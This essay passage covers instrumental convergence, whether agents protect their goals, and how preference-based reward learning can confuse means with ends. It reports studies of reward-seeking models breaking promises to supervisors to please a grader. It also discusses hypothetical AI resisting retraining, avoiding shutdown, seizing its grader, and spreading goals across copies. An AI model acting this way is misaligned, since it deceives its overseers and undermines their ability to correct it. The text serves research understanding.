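His proofs assume that agents are certain their utilities will not change. People often can't assume this, and it affects how much they want power, because more options are valuable to an agent that trusts its later self to use them well. The shopper on a diet who avoids the sweets aisle is giving up options on purpose. Someone who expected to become a vampire might prefer not to leave the vampire a fortune.

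### Would an agent protect its goals?

Of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, goal preservation describes people least well. He predicts that agents will protect their final goals in order to achieve them. People do protect some of their goals, and most would refuse a pill that made them love daytime television. But they also choose to emigrate or have children, knowing that this may change what they want.

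In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist used this difference to question a common picture of advanced AI. In that picture, a fixed goal, separate from the rest of the mind, determines how the mind uses its abilities, and nothing the mind learns can change the goal. Human minds don't work this way, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of magnetic materials at thirty. If the goal had been fixed at eight, the thirty-year-old would still be using their abilities to pursue a child's idea of a spaceship. An AI system without a fixed goal might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are, which could make it much less dangerous.

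Human motivation is good evidence that great ability doesn't require a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about what training will produce, because engineers don't build AI systems the way evolution built people. Some readers replied that agents under pressure to make consistent decisions will tend to settle on a fixed goal, even if they start without one. Others added that an agent with changeable goals might build a successor with a fixed one, because the successor would get more done.

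People sometimes make their values simpler and more consistent by reflecting on them, but they rarely try to make them permanent. If this is because they are unsure what their goals are, as Bostrom suggests, they have a reason to wait, since they might make the wrong goals permanent. The argument that reflection leads to stable goals is more convincing for an agent that is already sure what it wants.

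The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require goal preservation even then. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. Suppose that on Monday a writer wants to finish her novel and works on it all day. On Tuesday she no longer wants to finish it, so she stops. She was means-rational on both days, because she worked on the novel while she wanted to finish it and stopped when she no longer did. She may have been foolish to give it up, but that would be a failure of ends-rationality.

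The argument is harder to apply to a change that someone sees coming. Suppose that on Monday, while she still wants to finish the novel, the writer takes a pill that she knows will remove the desire. This makes her less likely to finish it, much as burning the manuscript would. A machine that knows its developers will retrain it next week is in a similar position, because it still has its old goal when it decides whether to let them. And even if a rational agent is free to let its goals change, it may also be free to resist. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore give a reason to doubt that every rational agent would protect its goals, but their argument leaves open the possibility that some would.

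### Restraint built into means

The discussion so far treats instrumental goals as the main source of danger. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that an agent also has reason to pursue them with restraint. Someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But they can't smash the eggs or melt the oven while getting cocoa powder, because they still need both. The cocoa matters only as part of a plan, so getting it must not spoil the other parts.

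The restraint goes further in a restaurant kitchen where every chef wants the business to succeed. A chef baking a cake doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients that any dish might need. The chef should also leave the eggs where colleagues can find them. Clean plates and counter space are convergent means in Bostrom's sense, because they are useful for almost every dish, but the chef has no reason to hoard them when keeping them available helps the business.

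Wentworth and Lorell suggest building AI systems with instrumental goals at every level and no terminal goal. Such a system would avoid interfering with what most plans need, no matter whose plans they are. They hope it would also be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down.

One reader objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an aim. The reader predicted that without a shared aim, an agent that pursued only widely useful things would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and would have no reason to respect anyone who wanted something else. A defender answered that the agent would build these only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave them easy for others to use. The first reader then found the idea more promising, but still suspected that constraints strict enough to protect everyone would leave the agent almost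 unable to act. Another reader pointed out that a chef's rules do little to keep the kitchen pleasant for cockroaches.

The objection seems right, at least for these examples. The chef protects the eggs because they serve the same end as the cake, and would have no such reason to leave clean plates for a rival restaurant. It is also unclear what would motivate a system with no terminal goal. Self-esteem, confidence and achievement form a loop, and all three would be worthless unless at least one had value of its own.

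Human experience supports the part of the argument about shared ends. A parent saving for a child's education will not usually sell the child's bed to raise the money. But this restraint depends on the parent remembering what the money is for. If saving becomes an end in itself or a habit, its original purpose no longer limits how the parent saves.

### The motives of current AI systems

Thorstad supports his optimism with examples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He contrasts such models with simpler systems, such as one that learned to collect keys in a game and ignore the chests the keys were meant to open.

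His examples are good evidence that language models can recognise a bad interpretation of a goal, but later research on reward-seeking shows that they are weaker evidence about what the models will do. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores what a model does. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even if its developers or users want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, the two music students, Brad and Jane, behaved alike while attending class led to both a good grade and a love of music.

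*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred completing tasks. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

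| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version often mentioned the grader's preference in its written reasoning and sometimes acknowledged the conflict before breaking the promise, so it evidently understood that someone wanted it to be honest. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

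These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results show what reinforcement learning can produce, not how the finished model behaves. The trend also varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation, rather than a trait a model either has or lacks. A model might respond to the user in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. This is closer to shard theory's account of people, in which motives are strongest in situations like those that formed them, than to a fixed goal that controls all behavior. In that respect, nostalgebraist's doubts about a single controlling goal fit current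 systems fairly well.

But training may favour some motives over others even if no fixed goal governs behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had found a similar pattern in a simpler model.

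A rough example shows why the variety of training tasks might matter. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks, divided equally between ten kinds. A trick that works for only one kind can help at most 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can help all 1,000 times. With a hundred kinds, the trick can help at most ten times, but working out what the grader wants can still help every time. Training would therefore strengthen this general strategy much more than any of the tricks.

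This kind of convergence works differently from Bostrom's. His agents start with a final goal and reason their way to the means that would serve it. Here, training strengthens whatever leads to reward in many situations, whether or not the AI has a stable final goal or plans very far ahead. Human departures from the terminal-and-instrumental model, such as goals that drift or depend on the situation, therefore weaken the argument that starts from a fixed goal but not this one. This makes them less reassuring about machines than they might seem.

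Training need not favour a desire for power, though, or even for reward exactly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several related motives that training could favour, and says AI systems will probably not end up with a pure version of any of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such motives might be unstable. If one copy of a system adopted an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, it might pass it to other copies through shared memory.

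The danger of reward-seeking also depends on whether a system wants reward as a means or an end. Some systems might want a grader's approval for its own sake, while others might want it only to avoid retraining or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish these, because both kinds of system try to please the grader while it is watching. An experiment modeled on outcome devaluation might distinguish them by convincing a system that the grader's approval could no longer affect anything else it wanted. A system that wanted approval only as a means should then stop trying to please the grader, and might pursue its underlying goals in other ways. A system that wanted approval for its own sake would keep trying to please the grader, but it would also have a reason to take control of the grading.

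## Mistaking means for ends when machines learn human preferences

An automatic grader needs a standard, and developers often derive one from people's choices. A system that learns from these choices can mistake a means for an end. This is a mistake only if the people have definite terminal goals, which we assume for now.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

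Suppose Alice is thinking of her health. Vegetables are worth −1 to her for their taste and 5 for their effect on her health, while ice cream is worth 3 for its taste and does nothing for her health:

Vegetables = −1 + 5 = 4

Ice cream = 3 + 0 = 3

Ice cream as healthy as vegetables = 3 + 5 = 8

If a woman eats vegetables only as a means to some other end, an assistant that treats eating them as her terminal goal will keep serving them and have no reason to look for the option she would like best.

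### Learning rewards from comparisons

A programmer can write down a chess player's terminal goal exactly, as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) explains that writing down the goal is difficult and perhaps impossible in more complex settings. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised learning the rewards from comparisons instead.

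1. A person looks at two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A computer finds the reward function that best explains many such choices.
3. The system trains to earn as much of this learned reward as it can.

The second step needs a model of how people choose. The usual model gives each clip a score and, like other noisy models of choice, makes the probability of picking a clip proportional to exp(score). Under this model, people pick a clip one point ahead of the other 73% of the time, and one three points ahead 95% of the time.

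Researchers disagree about what the score should contain. In the usual model, it is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the value of the state in which the clip ends, meaning the further reward the person expects from there:

Usual score = rewards during the clip

Alternative score = rewards during the clip + value of the final state

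Suppose people compare two clips of a robot that has to reach some treasure and loses one point for each step. In one clip, the robot loses one point and ends up at the left edge of a grid. In the other, it loses two points but gets closer to the treasure. The usual model of human preferences predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip that loses fewer points, but most people would probably choose the one that makes progress. Someone who believed that the robot could leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure, might choose the first clip. People's choices therefore depend on their beliefs about what happens next, as well as on their goals.

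If people choose in this way and a computer uses the usual model, it will count expected future reward as present reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in one case, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value apart from a constant. In this case, each comparison shows two possible next steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others. The reward for the starting state cancels out because both steps share it, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The usual model can fit that choice only by assigning different rewards to those states.

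Alice values vegetables one point more than ice cream overall, so she chooses them about 73% of the time. The learned reward would put vegetables one point above ice cream, although she values their taste alone four points less.

Longer clips contain more information about the rewards along the way, so the result is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, and define it with the equation:

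c × learned reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the learned reward consists entirely of value. The numbers c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale of the learned reward, which matters no more than the scale of a utility function.

### A small error with a large effect

Treating means as ends can do harm, because a system rewarded for useful steps may not take the steps a person would take. Marklund and colleagues showed this with a three-state example.

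An agent starts in a common state, which is worth 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 0.01 chance of reaching a halfway state, which is worth −1. From there it can go straight to the goal, which is worth 20, or stay where it is. After reaching the goal it returns to the common state.

A full trip takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one halfway and one at the goal. The best the agent can do is to keep making these trips:

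True reward per step = (−1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.19

Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the halfway state 1 instead of −1:

Learned reward per step = (1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.21

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps making trips to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Reaches the halfway state and stays there | −1 | 1 |

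An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore go to the halfway state and never leave. People value that state only because it leads to the goal, and staying there is the worst thing the agent could do. Unlike Mill's miser, who first wanted money for what it could buy, this agent treats the means as an end from the start.

The learned reward in this example has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and about 0.06 would be enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a much smaller degree is enough if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. If the learned reward consists entirely of value, as it does after the one-step comparisons, the agent gets stuck once the goal is worth slightly more than 1.

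They suggest that an environment is vulnerable when it has both of these features:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

Alice's meals lack this combination. Her assistant might serve vegetables every night, and she would miss out on a better dessert, but she would still get the health benefits she eats vegetables for.

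A more worrying example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for increasingly long periods. A system that learned from their transcripts might treat each short success as an end. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could get more of these successes by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The company could correct this once someone noticed, but the system might then treat another intermediate step as an end.

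Mistaking means for ends could even make a system avoid shutdown when shutdown is the person's goal. If each step towards shutdown earns some reward, the system may earn the most by taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down. Unlike Bostrom's agents, this system would stay on because its learned reward treats progress towards shutdown as an end.

The last two examples are hypothetical, and the theorem about small degrees of conflation covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to mix reward and value in exactly the same proportion in every state. They leave a more general theorem and tests in real environments to future work.

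### When rewarding progress is harmless

Engineers often reward progress towards a goal, which they call reward shaping, because a system rewarded only at the end can take a very long time to learn anything. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a system learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

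Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this problem. A designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds this extra reward to every move:

Extra reward = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if future rewards count in full and less than 1 if they count for less. The best behaviour stays the same whatever potentials the designer chooses. If γ is 1, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, so the agent gains none of this extra reward by going in circles. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling the original, could make the wrong behaviour best in some environments.

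Klassen (2016), in a lecture also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical version of the bicycle problem. Each ordinary move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward, each move back subtracts 3. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

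The same method works in the three-state example. Suppose the common state has a potential of 0 and the other two states each have a potential of 2. The agent earns an extra 2 when it reaches the halfway state, earns nothing extra for staying there, and loses 2 when it returns from the goal to the common state. Staying halfway still scores −1 per step, and making trips still scores about 0.19.

Klassen notes that the value of each state would make a particularly helpful potential, because the reward for each move would then reflect how much closer it brought the agent to doing well. Value is therefore an excellent guide when the agent is rewarded for changes in it, but it can be disastrous when the agent earns it again for every step it stays in the same place.

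### Mistaking advantage for reward

People may also judge a clip by how well the system acted in its situation. Someone watching a beginner play chess might approve of a good move in a losing position. An action's advantage measures how good it is compared with the best available action. The best action has an advantage of 0, and a worse one has a negative advantage equal in size to the reward the agent can expect to lose by choosing it.

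Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when people choose by advantage but a computer assumes they choose by reward. The reward it learns is then an estimate of advantage. If the estimate is exact, the mistake doesn't harm the agent's final behaviour. In the three-state example, staying halfway has an advantage of about −1.19, because the agent gets −1 when it could have been averaging 0.19. Going on to the goal has an advantage of 0, so the agent goes on.

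This result follows from reward shaping, because using each state's value as its potential turns the original reward into advantage. An agent can also learn faster from advantage than from the original reward, because advantage gives immediate feedback on how good each action is.

Estimates are rarely exact, though, and small errors can matter if they add up around a loop. Suppose a robot should leave a room, but the learned reward for pacing back and forth is slightly above 0. The robot can collect more and more reward by pacing, so it will never leave. If the reward for every loop is slightly below 0, a robot that should continue its task will try to end it. Comparisons between clips of the same length do little to prevent such errors, because adding the same amount to every step does not change which clip has the higher score.

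Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated people who chose by advantage. They compared an agent that used the estimate as a reward with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the prediction based on loops was correct about which would do better. Adding clips from after a task had ended, where the agent could earn nothing more, reduced the errors in the estimates but didn't eliminate them.

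Knox and colleagues also reinterpret how developers trained ChatGPT and some other language models. The developers learned a score from people's comparisons of replies, then trained the model to give high-scoring replies without adding up the scores over a conversation. With this training, the model should learn the same behaviour whether the score measures reward or advantage. The distinction would matter if developers added up the scores as rewards over a long conversation. Knox and colleagues based this argument on how training works and did not test it on language models.

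### Stuck on a ladder

An older experiment with video games seems to show an agent treating a means as an end. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned. In a separate test, they stopped updating the reward learned in a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In three of the games, the new agent earned more and more of the learned reward while its real score collapsed.

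In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A video shows the agent earning a high learned reward as it climbs, then staying on the ladder instead of continuing. Marklund and colleagues think this suggests conflation of reward and value. The agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely but can complete the level only once.

The ladder illustrates the danger well but is weaker evidence about its cause. Ibarz and colleagues used a program instead of a human judge in most of these experiments, apparently including the run that produced the ladder video. The program chose whichever clip had more reward under the game's own rules, so it gave no credit for progress toward the key. The researchers note that learned rewards can be slightly mistimed, which an agent can exploit. The ladder may have earned reward because it came just before something that scored points.

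Their experiments with human judges are better evidence that people reward the means to a goal. The judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but in *Pong* and *Breakout* they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, judges penalised deaths, which the game's scoring did not, and the agent became passive. Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour. The researchers call these traps "reward pits".

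Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers stopped updating it. If they kept asking for comparisons, the judge could mark down a useless behaviour soon after it became common. This worked in short games with visible results, but it depends on someone recognising that the agent is stuck. That could take quite a while in therapy, where a patient's repeated one-minute successes might look like good treatment.

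### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy propose a remedy that does not require anyone to spot the behaviour afterwards. Their method learns a reward function and a value function from the same choices, then trains the system only on the reward. It can separate the two because every state in a clip contributes its reward, but only the final state contributes its value.

Suppose a person compares two clips from the three-state example. In one, the agent spends two steps in the common state and then reaches the halfway state. In the other, it spends those two steps in the halfway state and is still there at the end:

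Score of the first clip = 0 + 0 + value of the halfway state

Score of the second clip = −1 − 1 + value of the halfway state

Both clips end in the same place, so the value of ending there cancels out. The person will choose the first clip about 88% of the time, which shows that the halfway state is unpleasant in itself. Alice's assistant could use the same method by offering her ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. The health benefits would cancel out, and her choice would show which taste she prefers.

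The clips don't have to end in the same place, although it helps if they do. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with enough data, their method can recover a person's goals even if the person has false beliefs about the world. Their proof requires that a reward function can represent those goals, which may not be true of someone whose goals are unsettled. It also requires that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in the same way, and that the effect of a clip's ending on that imagined future eventually fades.

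They tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued the other corners highly. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both.

Marklund and Van Roy also compared what each method would learn from unlimited data, depending on how people choose. The table shows when the learned reward would match people's goals.

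| What people base their choices on | Method assumes reward only | Method assumes advantage | Method assumes reward plus value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus value | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Their method does at least as well as the others in each row, but it can still fail if people choose by advantage and have false beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can pass through the left wall may see moving left as the best action. The method would then learn that moving left is good in itself.

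It also needs a lot of data. When clips were three states long and ended in different places, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues use in their estimates, a person would need 20 hours to teach the robot about 25 squares. Comparing clips with the same ending made learning faster, especially when differences in value were large.

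An error of 0.1 might still be too much. In the three-state example, rewards range from −1 to 20, so an error of that size would be about 2 points. If it raised the reward of the halfway state, the agent would get stuck there just as before. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, and that conflating them even slightly can cause serious harm.

Van Roy describes several other ways to improve what a system learns, such as having two AI systems debate which clip is better before a person decides, or having a system judge clips by principles written by people. These methods could reduce the effort of judging or make judgements better informed, but they don't by themselves separate means from ends, because a well-informed person still has good reason to prefer a clip that leads to something useful later.

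Another proposal is for the system to track its uncertainty and ask before doing anything risky. When King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant his food as well. Gold was presumably a means for Midas, and one question might have been enough to remind him of that. But a system can ask such a question only if it has noticed that there may be a further end, and people often misjudge whether they want something for its own sake.

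## Learning values that are mixed, unsettled or still forming

Better questions could help Alice's assistant because her tastes and her wish to be healthy are definite. Many people's goals are less definite. They may enjoy an activity partly because it is useful, want different things in different settings, or still be acquiring a taste. A system that learns from these people can also make the opposite mistake of treating an end as only a means.

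### Removing the activity

If a machine's only information about a climber were that she was trying to reach the top, it might send her a helicopter. It might give the answers to someone enjoying a crossword, or a finished meal to someone who loves to cook. Each person would get the result they were working towards but lose the activity they cared about.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, had 289 American adults each rate nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent could do for them, from booking travel to supporting them in emotional distress. People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation. The scenarios were hypothetical and the result is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people value some tasks for more than the outcome.

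*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) reports that workers were keener to automate tasks they considered pointless than other tasks. Developers therefore can't just automate every task or none; they have to learn which ones people want to hand over.

### One choice with two explanations

Suppose Rosa usually cooks dinner instead of ordering a takeaway. She may cook because her own food is better, although she finds cooking a chore. Or she may think a takeaway is just as good but enjoy cooking.

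| Option | Worth to Rosa if she cooks for the food | Worth to Rosa if she enjoys cooking |
|---|---|---|
| She cooks | 7 − 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| She orders a takeaway | 3 | 3 |
| An assistant cooks her recipe | 7 | 3 |

Under the usual model of noisy choice, Rosa cooks on 88% of evenings whether she enjoys cooking or cares only about the food, so the assistant could not learn why she cooks by watching the same choice for a thousand more evenings. If it wrongly decides that she enjoys cooking, it leaves her with a chore, and she gets 5 instead of 7. If it wrongly decides that she cares only about the food, it takes over the cooking, and she gets 3 instead of 5.

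Offering to cook Rosa's recipe would distinguish the two explanations if her values were settled. But perhaps she enjoys cooking only because her family needs dinner, and would find it pointless once a machine could make the same meal. The offer would then change the value it was supposed to measure. She might also accept on a Tuesday and refuse on a Sunday, or accept because she is tired and regret it later. To learn from her answers, the assistant needs to know which reflect what she wants and which are mistakes.

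### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases and errors. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner that produced it.

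Even an observer who knew exactly what Rosa would do in every situation could explain it in incompatible ways. If she always cooks, for example:

- She likes cooking and does what she likes.
- She hates cooking and always does the opposite of what would suit her.
- She has no preferences at all, and her planner produces cooking whatever she wants.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. An assistant that assumed nothing about the planner could therefore do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

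When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Adding a few symbols to the program for the sensible explanation of Rosa's behaviour reverses both her wants and her planner, so the opposite explanation is about as simple. The explanation with no preferences may be simpler still, because it needs little more than a record of what she does. The sensible explanation also has to specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

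The argument that sensible explanations are more complex is informal, and how simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to measure it. But an assistant that could not tell what Rosa wants from its opposite would already be useless.

People are confident that Rosa doesn't always do the opposite of what she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this confidence can't come from observation alone. People judge one another using shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and a machine would need such assumptions too.

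Researchers usually assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors. Under that assumption, someone who means to go to bed early but stays up every night will seem to prefer staying up. Other researchers, including Owain Evans and colleagues, infer preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This method accounts only for the biases that researchers thought to include.

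Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. A system can then learn from a failed plan what someone wants, and give more weight to decisions the person considered for longer, such as what Rosa decided after a weekend's thought rather than what she said on a tired evening. This fits the evidence that people override habits when they have time. The assumption helps less with someone like the law student who has thought hard about rankings and still cares about the wrong thing by their own later standards. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that anyone can easily work out which apparent errors are good uses of limited resources.

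### When the system can change what people want

So far Rosa's assistant has only had to discover her values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems whose actions can also change a person's values.

In one of their examples, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original view. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0, and that the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them:

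One step = −100

Two steps = −100 + 100 = 0

Three steps = −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Over three or more steps, the system scores best by making Bob a believer, although he would have objected at the start. Other standards give different results:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | Shows him no conspiracy theories |
| Bob at each moment | Shows them throughout, if there are at least three steps |
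| Bob as he is at the end | Shows them throughout, even if there is only one step |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Shows him nothing |

If a system serves Bob's original values, the result depends on when it learns them. If it first met Bob when he was a believer, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he changed his mind. Serving a person's original values can also mean changing them for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

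The scores alone don't show which influence is acceptable. They could also describe a student who finds string quartets tedious, hears one, and comes to love them. Most people would welcome that change and object to what happened to Bob. They would probably cite how each change came about and whether the new attitude was a good one to have, which the scores don't measure.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either allowed objectionable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a system that uses Bob's ratings at each moment would have no incentive to convert him if it planned only one step ahead. But planning this way could encourage clickbait, which pleases people right away and disappoints them later.

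Their examples are very simple, and the system in them already has correct information about how Bob will feel in each state. Real systems would have to estimate this, and even perfect estimates wouldn't settle whose judgement counts. Under Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves, Rosa could choose the weights for her own selves, but an assistant that gave weight to her future self could raise its score by making that self easier to please.

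### What newer methods assume about people

Some methods still look for a stable set of ends. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) recommend separating ends from means before fitting any numbers. A designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time, while avoiding tolls is a way to save money. The designer then finds a way to measure each fundamental objective and asks a person to compare imaginary journeys.

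Suppose the person prefers a 20-minute trip costing £5 to a free trip of 30 minutes. They then value ten minutes at £5 or more, and the next question can narrow that range. Each new question falls within the range left open by earlier answers, so either reply is consistent with them. The person's answers therefore never contradict each other, even if they would have answered the first question differently the day before.

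This approach assumes that asking people why eventually reveals their ends, that those ends can be measured, and that people trade them off in a weighted sum. These assumptions are reasonable for many journeys, but less so for the students whose reasons ran in circles, or for Rosa if her enjoyment of cooking depends on the dinner. The questions could also lead a designer to mistake an end for a means. Someone who takes the coast road because they love it might mention that it has less traffic, and the designer might then give them a car that takes the motorway whenever it is faster.

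*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know what they like. Its example is a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. The way this viewer learns affects how much a system can learn from them.

If the system assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which genre is best but not by how much. A viewer who always watches thrillers might find everything else unbearable or like every genre equally. The system can learn more if the viewer's choices stay somewhat noisy while their estimates of how much they like each genre become more accurate. If such a viewer ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.7 more than comedies,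 and comedies ln(30/10) ≈ 1.1 more than documentaries.

Both versions assume that the viewer is discovering a fixed true reward. That assumption fits the tourist who tries Vegemite, but not Jane, the aspiring music lover, if she is acquiring a new end. A system that treated her early boredom as noisy evidence about a fixed taste might recommend that she drop the class.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume much less stability. They think preferences have several layers, from immediate wants to instrumental goals, identity and broad values, and that people form them partly by interacting with other people and technology. A system should still try to improve a person's well-being, but within limits on how it changes them:

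- It should avoid creating lasting conflict between the layers.
- The person should still approve of what happened when they look back.
- It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob's case shows why no single limit is enough. Once he is a believer, he approves of his conversion, so a limit based on his later approval would not prevent it. The limit on speed would, but it might also stop a good tutor from helping Jane. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a tutoring system with a human tutor, and accept that no intervention would be the wrong comparison for someone with an addiction. They do not say how large each limit should be. Deciding that would require judging which changes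 are improvements, much as Callard's account of aspiration does.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against using preferences as the target for general-purpose AI systems. They say a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons for the ranking and the values behind it, such as honesty or beauty. They propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards.

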